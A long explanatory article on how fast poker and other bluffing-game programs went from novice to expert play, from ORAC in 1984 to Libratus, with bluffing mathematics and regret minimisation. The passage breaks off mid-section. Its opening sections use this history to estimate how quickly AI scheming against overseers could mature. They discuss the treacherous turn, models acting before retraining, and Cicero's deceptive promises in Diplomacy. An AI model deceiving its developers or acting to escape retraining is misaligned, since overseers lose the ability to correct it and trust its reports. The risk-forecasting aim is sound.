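# How fast AI systems moved from novice to expert play in bluffing and social-deception games

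## Bluffing, skill levels and how to measure the time between them

In bluffing and social-deception games, players hide something from one another, such as cards, a role or a plan, and can gain by making others believe something false about it. Poker is the best-known example. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances in private and then move their armies, sometimes against an ally they have just reassured. In Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, a secret minority tries to pass as members of the majority. Programmers have built computer players for such games since the early 1980s. The first ones were weak, but in several of the games, later ones now beat strong human players.

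How long AI systems took to go from novice to expert play in bluffing and social-deception games matters to people who study the risks of AI. It may help them estimate how long AI systems would take to become good at deceiving the people who run them, if they began by doing it clumsily. Researchers cannot yet answer that question directly. Ten years would give developers plenty of time to notice and respond, but a few months might not.

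People disagree about whether AI deception would go through a clumsy phase. The LessWrong wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* describes two views. Nick Bostrom's is that a weak AI would behave cooperatively and pursue its own ends only once it was too strong to stop. Ben Goertzel replied in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become hard to maintain. On that view, failed deceptions would come first, a scenario nicknamed the "sordid stumble". According to the forum post *Preparing for a warning shot*, clumsy attempts might also occur because developers retrain and replace models often, and a model that expected to lose its goals in the next round might act before it was ready.

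By contrast, another post, *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be when they first emerge?*, predicts that developers who catch a model scheming will withdraw it, train against the behaviour, or show the model that they caught it. Scheming would then persist only once models were roughly capable enough to succeed at it. If that is right, the period of visible, clumsy scheming could be short even if the underlying skill improves slowly.

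### Scheming, strategic deception and reference classes

Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study of incidents that users had posted online, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) require both concealment and an unintended goal. They consider an AI agent that openly ignores an instruction misaligned, but not scheming unless it also conceals something. The annotator guide for *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, also requires a long-term goal of self-protection or of gaining power. The broader definition suits a question about skill better, since hiding a small misdeed and hiding a large one probably draw on similar abilities.

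Strategic deception means causing false beliefs in others to achieve a goal. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception similarly, as a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs and serves some end other than truth. They avoid claiming that AI systems literally have beliefs or desires. A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), also sets intentions aside and looks at whether a signal misleads its receiver to the sender's benefit. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the term more narrowly and count strategic deception as a form of scheming, because they require the goal behind it to be misaligned. That would exclude nearly all deception in games, since a poker program that bluffs is doing what its makers built it to do.

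*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the old attempts to teach language to apes, separates the capability to scheme from the propensity to do it, and notes that systems with both are the most worrying. In a game, the programmers supply the propensity by rewarding wins, so the history of games can show only how fast the capability grew once somebody wanted it.

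Forecasting from that history treats the games as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman advised forecasters to pick more than one reference class and compare the statistics. If the classes disagree, the forecaster has more thinking to do. The essay *Taboo "Outside View"* warns that people often call loose analogies reference classes, when a proper reference class needs a large sample and a close resemblance to the new case. A handful of games is a small sample, and poker may not closely resemble scheming.

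### A bluff in numbers

A player bluffs by acting as if they hold a stronger or different position than they do, so that others will respond wrongly. On the last round of betting, players can work out how often to bluff, although *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) notes that many people regard bluffing as a test of nerve and psychological insight.

*The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, gives the simplest model. Two players have each put 50 chips into the pot, making 100. One of them, the bettor, is equally likely to hold a certain winner or a certain loser. The opponent knows those chances but cannot see the hand. The bettor can check or bet 100. If the bettor checks, the stronger hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the 100, and then the stronger hand takes everything.

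With a winner the bettor should always bet, since betting can only add to the gain. The difficulty is how often to bet with a loser. Write P for the pot and B for the bet, and let s be the share of the bettor's bets that are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins P + B when the bet is a bluff and loses B when it is not, so a call earns on average

s(P + B) − (1 − s)B.

If this is above zero, the opponent should always call, and if it is below zero, the opponent should always fold. The bettor does best by setting the expression to zero, which leaves the opponent nothing to exploit and gives s = B/(P + 2B). With a pot and a bet of 100 each, s is 100/300, or one third.

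The same method gives the opponent's calling frequency, c. A bluff wins P when the opponent folds and loses B when the opponent calls, so it earns (1 − c)P − cB on average. Setting that to zero gives c = P/(P + B), which is one half in the example. Over 100 typical hands, the bettor bets all 50 winners and 25 of the 50 losers, and the opponent calls half of those 75 bets.

The table gives the bettor's average profit per hand, in chips, for three ways of playing the losing hands.

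| Bettor's play with a losing hand | Opponent folds to every bet | Opponent calls every bet |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | +50 |
| Bluffs half the time | +25 | +25 |
| Always bluffs | +50 | 0 |

If a player never bluffs, an opponent who notices can fold to every bet. The player then wins only the 50 chips the opponent had already put in when holding a strong hand, and loses 50 when holding a weak one. If a player always bluffs, the opponent can always call. Either mistake reduces the player's average profit from 25 chips per hand under correct play to zero.

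*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* had already published equivalent formulas in 1971, and the magazine Card Player explains the bluffing share to ordinary readers. In its example, the bet is half the pot and the share drops to 50/200, or a quarter. A smaller bet lets the opponent call for less money relative to the pot, so a smaller share of the bettor's bets can be bluffs.

The two correct strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both strategies involve chance. If a bettor bluffed on a fixed schedule, the opponent would soon work it out. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) traces the formal study of bluffing to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding work on game theory, and explains that many games have no equilibrium unless players can randomise.

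In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a program for several board and card games, calls this "perfect defence". The opponent in the example still loses 25 chips a hand, but only because the bettor has the better seat, and this cancels out over a match in which the players keep swapping seats. The guarantee means much less with three or more players.

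Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its worst possible opponent. In the example, the game is worth 25 chips a hand to the bettor. A bettor who never bluffs, or who always bluffs, earns 0 against the worst opponent and so has an exploitability of 25 chips a hand. The equilibrium bettor has an exploitability of zero.

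A strategy with zero exploitability does not necessarily win the most. Against an opponent who folds to every bet, the equilibrium bettor makes 25 a hand, while constant bluffing would make 50. But if the opponent starts calling, constant bluffing makes 0. *StratFormer* (2026), a system that tries to model its opponents, faces the same trade-off, because the best response to one opponent wins more but can be highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong.

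Real poker is much harder than the example. The model requires both players to arrive at the same estimate of the bettor's chances, which Ferguson and Ferguson say would be extraordinary. They extend the model to several rounds of betting and find that the chance of holding a winner affects how often to start a bluff, but not how often to continue it in later rounds. Full games are far too large to work out by hand. Bowling and colleagues count 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points in two-player limit hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Programs eventually mastered it by regret minimisation, a method in which a program plays against itself repeatedly and shifts towards the actions that would have worked better.

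### From bluffs to lies

The bettor in the example says nothing, and the opponent is not mistaken about how the bettor plays. The bluff works because the cards are hidden and the bettor bluffs at the right frequency. The opponent can know that exactly one bet in three is a bluff and still be unable to profit from it.

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) distinguishes lying from deception and shows that either can happen without the other. Lying depends on words having accepted meanings, while deception depends on a model of how the audience will interpret a message. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings and asks how a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender could fool an enemy who has every reason to distrust it. In some of the model's main cases, the message fools only players whose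 reasoning is limited, and fully rational players exploit them without being fooled themselves.

This difference probably matters more than any other for what we can learn about scheming from games. A program can in principle find a correct bluff from the rules alone, and that bluff will hold up against a perfect opponent. But a lie only succeeds if the listener believes it, so the liar has to know something about the listener and has no formula like B/(P + 2B) to use.

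Games vary in how tightly their rules constrain deception. In the card game Bluff, which *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses to study deception in language models, players put cards face down and state their rank. The rules fix what that statement means, and an opponent's challenge immediately reveals whether it was true. Bargaining is less constrained. Park and colleagues describe a negotiating program from Meta that learned to feign interest in items it did not need so that it could later "concede" them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, also includes omission, such as a negotiator's silence about its real preferences. Deception is least constrained in Diplomacy, where Meta's program Cicero promised to protect one player after agreeing with another to attack that player.

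Scheming would belong at Cicero's end of this range or beyond it, because a scheming system would have to fool particular people who had not agreed to play a game. Poker players all know that bluffing is allowed, but *The Moral Poker Face* points out that this shared knowledge is missing in everyday life. People who don't expect a bluff may be easier to fool than poker professionals, but they can inspect the system and its records, which poker players are not allowed to do to an opponent.

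### Thresholds and units

Measuring how fast programs improved requires two fixed levels of play. A novice-level program follows the rules and sometimes deceives, but loses to an ordinary experienced human. An expert-level program beats strong human specialists over enough games to rule out luck. The crossing time is the number of calendar years between the first novice-level program and the first expert-level one in the same game.

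Luck makes skill hard to measure in poker. The standard measure is bb/100, the number of big blinds a player wins or loses per 100 hands, where the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. Researchers also use thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single hand of two-player limit hold'em at around 5 big blinds. With that much variation, it takes about 27,000 hands to distinguish an average win of 5 bb/100 from chance at the 95% level, and four times as many for half that win rate. An edge of 1 mbb per hand would be indistinguishable from chance even after a lifetime of play, which they define as 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years.

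Both thresholds are based on match results because the alternatives measure something else. Counting bluffs would not distinguish a program that bluffs on purpose from one that bets a weak hand by mistake. *Poker Arena* (2026), a test of language models at poker, has a second model read the player's reasoning and judge whether each bluff was intentional. This method cannot be applied to older programs, which produced no reasoning to read. Exploitability is a stricter standard than beating people, and often it cannot be computed. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the exact figure cannot be computed for two-player no-limit poker. A partial test still found programs from the annual computer poker competition to be four times as exploitable as a player who folds every hand.

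The lower threshold is less certain than the upper one. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, dated the stages of limit hold'em and found more than 14 years from the first attempt to above-average play in 1997, then 18 more to superhuman play in 2015. But it notes that developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so the date at which one first matched an average player is partly guesswork. The 2015 date is also debatable, because although a program became unbeatable in practice that year, another had defeated a team of professionals years before. Estimates made the same way for other games include more than 30 years for Go in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and about 21 for StarCraft in Korzekwa (2020).

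The number of years between two skill levels depends on how many people were working on a game and what hardware they could afford, so it is useful to count compute doublings as well. If an earlier system used an amount of computation C<sub>1</sub> and a later one used C<sub>2</sub>, the number of doublings between them is log<sub>2</sub>(C<sub>2</sub>/C<sub>1</sub>). A thousandfold increase is about 10 doublings, and a millionfold increase about 20. The comparison is fair only if both amounts cover the same stage of computing, because some programs do most of their computing before a match and others during it. The number is negative if the later system used less computation. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, needed far less than earlier poker programs because it had better algorithms.

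The time from weak to expert play can mean either of two intervals. The whole range runs from the first weak player to the first expert one, and the last stretch runs from a clear loss against the best humans to a clear win. Which one is relevant to scheming depends on whether Bostrom or Goertzel is right. The whole range is the better guide if early schemers are as inept as Goertzel expected, and the last stretch is better if scheming first takes hold only when it is nearly good enough to succeed. The two can differ greatly. In no-limit hold'em, the early program ORAC mostly lost to champions in 1984, and Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin 33 years later, in 2017. Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, had finished behind professionals in 2015, two years before that win, by a margin small enough to count as a statistical tie.

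## Two-player limit poker, 1984 to 2015

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares five more, which the dealer turns up in stages between rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of every bet and caps the number of raises. Programmers needed decades to build programs that could master even its two-player form. The early programs bluffed according to rules a human expert had written, and professionals lost only to later programs that calculated when to bluff.

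### Programs with hand-written rules

Mike Caro, a poker player and author, wrote ORAC in the early 1980s for a modified Apple II computer. In *Decades later, poker history repeats itself*, Caro (2008) recalls that ORAC began as a limit player but switched to no-limit before its public matches in 1984. He gives no rule for when ORAC bluffed, but describes how he prepared it for an opponent's bluff. He expected the former world champion Doyle Brunson to open with a bluff, so he set ORAC to call on the first hand with any pair, or with ace-jack or better. Brunson bet heavily on the first hand but had the better cards, and ORAC lost the match at once. In the rematch, ORAC held two-thirds of the chips when Brunson ran out of time and conceded.

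The reigning champion, Tom McEvoy, also beat ORAC, with some luck. In *World Series of Poker Memories*, McEvoy describes betting most of a stack on ace-nine. ORAC called with ace-queen, a stronger hand, but McEvoy won when a nine came. A few matches like these are not enough to judge a program's skill, and because they were no-limit, ORAC is at best a rough starting point for a history of limit play.

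The better-documented history starts in 1997, when researchers at the University of Alberta formed a group to build a program called Loki. Its lead designer, Darse Billings, had played poker professionally. In *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, Billings (2006) explains how Loki and its successor Poki chose their bets. After the first three shared cards, the program compared its hand with all 1,081 pairs of cards that an opponent might hold. With the ace of diamonds and queen of clubs, on a board of jack, four and three, it would beat 628 of those pairs, tie with 9 and lose to 444. Counting each tie as half a win, that gives a hand strength of 0.585.

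The program then weighted each pair by how well it fitted the opponent's betting so far, and allowed for cards still to come:

effective strength = strength + (1 − strength) × chance of improving.

Billings wrote rules that turned this number, the size of the pot and other details into probabilities of folding, calling and raising. Loki chose its action at random using those probabilities, so it could bluff whenever the rules gave a weak hand some chance of raising.

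Good players could exploit Loki because it bluffed too rarely. Its raises usually meant strong cards, and an observant opponent learned more with every round of betting. It also disguised its strong hands too little. According to an early report in Card Player, it never slow-played, meaning it never just called with a strong hand to lure an opponent into betting more. Billings could not fix this by making Loki bluff more often, because the extra bluffs would have lost money to typical opponents, who call too often.

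More rules would probably not have solved the problem either. Billings cites Turbo Texas Hold'em, a commercial program that its author had refined for more than 15 years until it covered thousands of situations. Average players still beat it easily after a short period of learning. A later version of Loki did better by simulating the rest of the hand many times before each decision. It began to check-raise, which means checking a strong hand and then raising when the opponent bets, although it had no rule for doing so. But the simulations were unstable, and small errors in predicting the opponent could make the program raise every time.

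Loki and Poki played better than average at full tables of about ten players, where bluffing matters less because somebody usually has a hand worth calling with. They were weak in the two-player game, where Billings could beat Poki by more than 0.8 small bets per hand. In limit hold'em, a small bet equals the big blind, so that is over 80 bb/100, more than the 75 bb/100 a player would lose by folding every hand.

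### PsOpti

Around 2002, the Alberta group stopped writing rules for bluffing and tried to calculate an equilibrium strategy. The full game, with about 10<sup>18</sup> positions, was far too big to solve. *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, by Billings, Burch and colleagues, describes how they shrank it to models of about 10<sup>7</sup> positions, mainly by sorting hands into six or seven "buckets" and treating every hand in a bucket alike. They solved the models with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Each large calculation typically took less than a day. The resulting program, PsOpti, looked up the probabilities for its situation in a table and used them to choose an action at random.

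PsOpti's bluffs came from the calculation. The group had reserved one bucket for weak hands that could become very strong, such as four cards of one suit. Most of the bluffs in the solution used hands from that bucket, and PsOpti sometimes bet those hands exactly as it bet the strongest ones. Poker books already recommended bluffing with such hands, since they can still win if the opponent calls.

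More than 100 volunteers played PsOpti online. Against its strongest version, all five players the researchers classed as novices lost, all three they classed as masters won, and those in between had mixed results. Most of these matches were too short to be conclusive, but together they suggest that the program played at a roughly intermediate level.

The hardest test for this version of PsOpti was a match of about 7,000 hands against Gautam Rao, one of the world's best short-handed poker players. Rao played very aggressively at first and was 200 small bets behind after 3,700 hands. PsOpti kept calling with hands as weak as a single jack or queen, which is a mistake against most people but correct against someone who bluffs constantly. Rao then played less aggressively, won 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands, and finished ahead.

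The evidence that Rao, a professional, won by adapting is weak. His final margin was about 0.05 small bets per hand. If a single hand has a standard deviation of about 6 small bets, as Billings and colleagues report, the standard error over 7,000 hands is about 0.07, which is larger than the margin. A later analysis in Billings's thesis attributes much of the turnaround to the cards dealt.

Billings's own results are better evidence that people could exploit PsOpti. After studying its style for many thousands of hands, he beat it at more than ten times the rate of any other human. The program bet too automatically after an opponent checked, which left it open to check-raises. When it acted weak, it usually had weak cards. It also folded to single small bets in pots that were already large, because the researchers had joined separate models for the early and late betting that did not quite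 fit together. An expert could have learned how to beat it from a few sentences of advice, and the advice would have kept working because PsOpti never changed its strategy.

Some opponents overestimated PsOpti. After losing a 1,000-hand match, one experienced player said "the bot has me figured out now", although PsOpti kept no record of how anyone played.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

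*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which could solve much larger models than earlier methods could. A program using CFR plays against itself and, for every action at each decision point, keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. This total is called the action's regret.

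Let v<sub>t</sub>(a) be what action a would have earned in iteration t, and let v<sub>t</sub> be what the program's current mixture of actions earned. The running regret is then

R<sub>t</sub>(a) = R<sub>t−1</sub>(a) + v<sub>t</sub>(a) − v<sub>t</sub>.

In the next iteration, the program plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

p<sub>t+1</sub>(a) = max(R<sub>t</sub>(a), 0) / Σ<sub>b</sub> max(R<sub>t</sub>(b), 0).

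If no action has positive regret, it can choose each with equal probability. The word "counterfactual" refers to how the method weights these values in a game with many decision points. It multiplies the values at each point by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player were trying to reach it.

The bettor-and-caller game from the previous section, now with a bet of only 50 into the pot of 100, shows how this produces bluffs. Suppose the bettor always bets winners but at first never bluffs, and the opponent at first calls half the time. If the opponent calls with frequency c, a bluff earns 100(1 − c) − 50c on average, while checking a loser earns nothing. If the bettor bluffs with a share b of the losers, then over one winning and one losing deal, calling earns the opponent 150b − 50 on average, while folding earns nothing.

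| Iteration | Losers bluffed | Bets called | Regret: bluff | Regret: check | Regret: call | Regret: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 25 | 0 | −25 | 25 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 25 | −100 | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 25 | −87.5 | 100 | −50 |

In the first iteration, a bluff would have earned 25 more than checking, so bluffing gains 25 of regret. The opponent has been calling bets that always come from winning hands, so folding also gains 25. In the second iteration, the bettor therefore bluffs with every losing hand and the opponent folds to every bet. Calling would now have earned 100, which raises its total regret to 75, against 25 for folding, so in the third iteration the opponent calls three times in four. Bluffing then loses 12.5 on average, and the regret for checking starts to recover.

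This procedure contains no instructions about bluffing or deception. The bettor starts to bluff because the opponent folds often enough to make bluffing profitable, and bluffs less once the opponent calls more often.

The strategies keep swinging from one iteration to the next, so CFR uses the average over all iterations. After 20 iterations of this example, the bettor has on average bluffed with 24% of losing hands and the opponent has called 66% of bets, compared with 33% and 67% at equilibrium. The averages can still change after that, but total regret grows more slowly than the number of iterations, so the regret per iteration shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, this moves the average strategies towards an equilibrium.

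CFR also needs much less memory than linear programming. Zinkevich and colleagues used it to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 10<sup>12</sup> states, about 100 times larger than earlier methods could handle. The no-limit program Libratus later used variants of CFR.

### Polaris against the professionals

Polaris, the Alberta group's next program, took its bluffing frequencies from strategies calculated with CFR. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, it had several of these strategies, each calculated with slightly altered payoffs. After every hand, Polaris compared their performance to decide which to use. It could therefore adapt somewhat, though it did not build a detailed model of its opponent.

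In July 2007 Polaris played the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver, in four sessions of 500 hands for each player. The two sides drew the first session and Polaris won the second, but Card Player's *Humans Still Masters of Computer Poker* reports that the humans won the last two. Laak attributed the win to him and Eslami playing their best game, and did not point to a flaw in the program.

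A year later, an improved Polaris played a team of online specialists in Las Vegas. These were duplicate matches, in which the same cards are played twice with the sides reversed, so that much of the luck cancels out (Harris, 2008, *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*). Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one, according to the Computer Poker Research Group (2008), as the Alberta team is formally known. The size of the human team is uncertain. Guinness World Records' *First poker bot to beat human professionals in a live tournament* counts six players, while Ho, in *U of A computer wins poker competition*, counts seven. Ho also calls the victory narrow.

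People usually date expert play in limit hold'em to Polaris's 2008 victory, but the program may not have improved much since its defeat in 2007. Bowling and colleagues later ran both versions against a nearly perfect opponent. The 2007 version lost 26 mbb per hand and the 2008 version lost 22, each with a margin of error of about 3. So the 2007 version was probably already close to professional level, and slightly different luck could have moved the date by a year.

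### Cepheus

In 1997, the year the Alberta group formed, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. In January 2015, Bowling and three colleagues announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. Johanson (2016), a co-author, calls the work a decade-long effort. Dozens of other research groups and hobbyists had worked on the game after an annual computer competition began in 2006.

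Cepheus calculated its strategy for the whole game, without grouping hands into buckets. Even after removing duplicates, such as hands that differ only in their suits, the researchers had 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> decision points. The regrets and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes, but the team compressed them to less than 11. They also used a faster variant of CFR called CFR+, which resets any negative regret to zero.

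The small example shows why the reset helps. After three iterations of ordinary CFR, checking has a regret of −87.5, so the bettor keeps bluffing with every losing hand through the fifth iteration, even though bluffing is no longer profitable. With CFR+, the bettor would check 44% of losing hands in the fourth iteration. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) later proved a bound on regret that partly explains the method's speed.

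The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each and took 1,579 iterations. One core would have needed about 900 years to do the same work. The finished strategy could lose at most 0.986 mbb per hand on average, just under the threshold at which a lifetime of play could reveal a weakness.

Like PsOpti, Cepheus bluffs by looking up the probability of each action and choosing at random according to those probabilities. It also conceals strong hands more thoroughly than most people do. Some strong players make the last permitted raise before the flop with many different hands. As the dealer, Cepheus almost never makes that raise, even with a pair of aces, the best starting hand. It is most likely to do so with a pair of twos, and even then it raises only 0.06% of the time.

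Visitors to the project's website could inspect the strategy and then play against it. Over two years, they played more than 3.5 million hands and lost an average of 170 mbb per hand. To separate skill from luck, the researchers ranked everyone who had played at least 500 hands by their results on half of their hands, then measured their results on the other half. Even the top fifth lost 87 mbb per hand, more than the 50 that professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker opponent.

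The researchers also played older programs against Cepheus. The table shows each program's average loss in mbb per hand and includes CFR-BR, the group's closest approximation to an equilibrium before Cepheus.

| Player | Year | Loss to its worst possible opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti (version 4) | 2003 | not calculated | 75 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
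| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2015 | 1 | – |
| Top fifth of website visitors | 2015–2017 | – | 87 |

The version of Polaris that beat professionals in 2008 had weaknesses that could in theory have made it lose ten times as much per hand as it lost to Cepheus. Its human opponents did not find these weaknesses in the few hundred hands each played.

Cepheus became unbeatable without modeling its opponents or adjusting to them, contrary to a prediction from the PsOpti years. Billings and colleagues had thought that a program would almost certainly have to model its opponents to surpass all humans. Rao agreed, and told them that with such a model their program would "kill everyone". Adapting might have helped Cepheus win more from weak players.

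### Eleven years or eighteen

How long AI took to master limit poker depends on which events count as the start and the finish. Programs reached expert level in 11 years, from Loki in 1997 to Polaris's win in 2008. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years, measured from Loki to Cepheus in 2015. Researchers spent the additional seven years removing weaknesses that professionals had not managed to exploit.

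The starting date is less certain. Loki earned its reputation for above-average play at full tables and in online play-money games, where its opponents were mostly weak. In the two-player game, according to Billings and colleagues, any competent human could easily beat the best programs before PsOpti. Loki was therefore a novice in the game that Polaris and Cepheus later mastered. This makes the 11 years a better measure of the time from novice to expert play than the label "above average" suggests. But Loki may not have been the first novice. Caro's limit version of ORAC was at least 14 years older, and nobody recorded how it did against ordinary players.

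Programs were rarely tested against average players, so it is also uncertain when programs overtook such players, but the website results offer indirect evidence. PsOpti lost 75 mbb per hand to Cepheus, with a margin of error of 24, while the best fifth of regular visitors lost 87. Those visitors may not have been typical poker players, and a program can do well against one opponent and badly against another. Still, the comparison suggests that programs had caught up with ordinary players by about 2003, roughly five years before they beat professionals.

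## No-limit poker against professionals, 2015 to 2019

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any whole number of chips, up to all they have left. The correct share of bluffs depends on the size of the bet, so a program needs an answer to thousands of possible sizes. The two-player game has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, compared with roughly 10<sup>14</sup> in limit hold'em. Researchers had calculated a complete strategy in advance for limit, with Cepheus, but could not do the same for no-limit.

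Researchers had been writing no-limit programs for some years before one faced top professionals. Andrew Gilpin, Tuomas Sandholm and Troels Bjerre Sørensen described one in 2008, two years after the annual computer poker competition began. These programs mostly played each other. Nobody seems to have recorded how the early ones did against ordinary experienced players, so 2008 is only an approximate date for novice-level play.

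### Claudico's loss

Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Claudico, which played four of the world's best two-player specialists at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk each played 20,000 hands. The organisers used duplicate matches to reduce the effect of luck, as in Polaris's 2008 contest. Ganzfried (2015), who helped to build Claudico, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the humans won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

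That result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, which implies a 95% margin of error of about 9 to 11 bb/100. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the match a statistical tie, whereas *DeepStack* repeats a poker website's description of a "huge margin of victory". The humans' lead was nearly twice the 5 bb/100 that professionals aim for, but 80,000 hands were too few to rule out luck at the 95% level. Li won 529,033 of the team's net 732,713 chips, while Les finished slightly behind Claudico.

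"As a human, you always try to get in people's heads," Li said in the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), but this didn't work against Claudico, which just followed its algorithms. Polk noticed that losing a large bet never changed how it played. He considered it a good player but not a top one.

### Two hands that went wrong

Claudico took its strategy from a simplified model of the game, solved by regret minimisation, that included only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, Claudico treated it as one of the nearest sizes in the model, chosen at random by a formula. If the bet is x times the pot and the nearest sizes are A and B times the pot, with A the smaller, the probability of rounding to A is

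f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

Suppose an opponent bets 75 into a pot of 100 and the model contains only bets of 50 and 100. The formula rounds the bet down to 50 with probability 3/7 and up to 100 with probability 4/7. The calling formula from the first section gives a correct calling frequency of 2/3 against a bet of 50 and 1/2 against a bet of 100. The overall calling frequency is therefore 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which is the correct frequency against a bet of 75.

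The rounding in this example does harm only if there is more betting to come. After a call, the real pot is 250, but Claudico would look up a strategy for a pot of 200 or 300.

This error led to one of Claudico's worst plays. Holding an ace and a four of the same suit, it put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, then folded before any shared cards appeared. Calling would have taken its remaining chips, about 10,000, and made the final pot 40,000, so it needed to win only 25% of the time to break even. It would have won about 33% of the time against its opponent's pair of nines.

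Claudico folded because it had rounded a raise down and was using a strategy for a pot to which it had contributed only 7,000 chips. In that pot, a call would have cost 13,000 and needed to win 32.5% of the time to break even. Against the pair of nines, calling was worth about 3,200 chips more than folding in the real pot, but only 200 more in the assumed pot. Polk later reviewed the log files with the team and agreed that the fold would have been reasonable if the assumed pot had been right. Ganzfried believes Polk saw these errors as Claudico's biggest weakness, since opponents who knew about them could deliberately choose bet sizes that caused them.

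Another hand shows a weakness in how Claudico bluffed. It bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with a very weak hand. Bets this large can be correct, and the formulas from the first section allow 48% of them to be bluffs, with the opponent calling only 8% of the time. But the bluff has to succeed 92% of the time to break even, so a small change in the chance that the opponent holds a very strong hand can determine whether the bluff is profitable.

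Three of the shared cards were spades, so an opponent with two more would have a flush. Claudico held no spade. An equally weak hand with one spade would have been better for bluffing, because it would leave fewer spades for the opponent. Claudico's calculation for the last betting round grouped the two hands together, so it could not favour the better one. Its makers removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim told them afterwards that, according to the players' analysis, Claudico had been making money with those bets.

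### Recalculating during the hand

Libratus, the group's next program, recalculated its strategy during play much more often than Claudico, which had done so only on the last betting round. Polk thought this recalculation was the strongest part of Claudico's game. But the method assumed that the opponent had followed Claudico's precomputed strategy up to that point, and an opponent could exploit that assumption by playing differently.

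*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a coin game between two players, here called Ann and Bob. Ann sees how a coin has landed, but Bob does not. Ann can either sell the coin or play it. Selling earns her 0.50 if the coin is heads and loses her 0.50 if it is tails. If she plays it, Bob guesses which side is up, and Ann loses 1 if he is right and wins 1 if he is wrong.

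Bob should guess tails 75% of the time. Ann then earns 0.50 on average by playing heads and loses 0.50 by playing tails, the same as she would get by selling, so she averages zero over the whole game. If the selling prices were reversed, Bob should guess heads 75% of the time. His best strategy therefore depends on what Ann could have earned by selling, even though he only guesses when she hasn't sold.

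Now suppose Bob recalculates as Claudico did. Based on his precomputed strategy, he assumes Ann plays three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails. The coin would then be heads 60% of the time when she plays, so his best response is to guess heads every time. Ann can exploit this by selling every heads and playing every tails, which earns her 0.75 on average.

A safe calculation gives Ann a choice for each side of the coin. She can enter the recalculated part of the game or take what she could have earned against Bob's old strategy. If Bob always guessed heads, she would enter only with tails and he would lose every time, so the calculation avoids that strategy. In poker, the program gives the opponent the same choice for every hand they might hold, so that the new strategy gives them no more than the old one did.

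Libratus used estimates of these values because strict limits had made earlier programs too cautious. Its protection against exploitation was therefore approximate, but its makers proved a bound on how much the estimates could weaken it.

From the third of the four betting rounds onwards, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again after each opposing bet, using the exact sizes of the bet and the pot. It also did this earlier in a hand if no more raises were possible. In Claudico's place in the ace-four hand, Libratus would have decided whether to call an all-in bet using the 10,000 chips it had actually put in.

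In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in small poker games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand. In the last row, the opponent uses a bet size missing from the program's model, and the program without recalculation has to round it.

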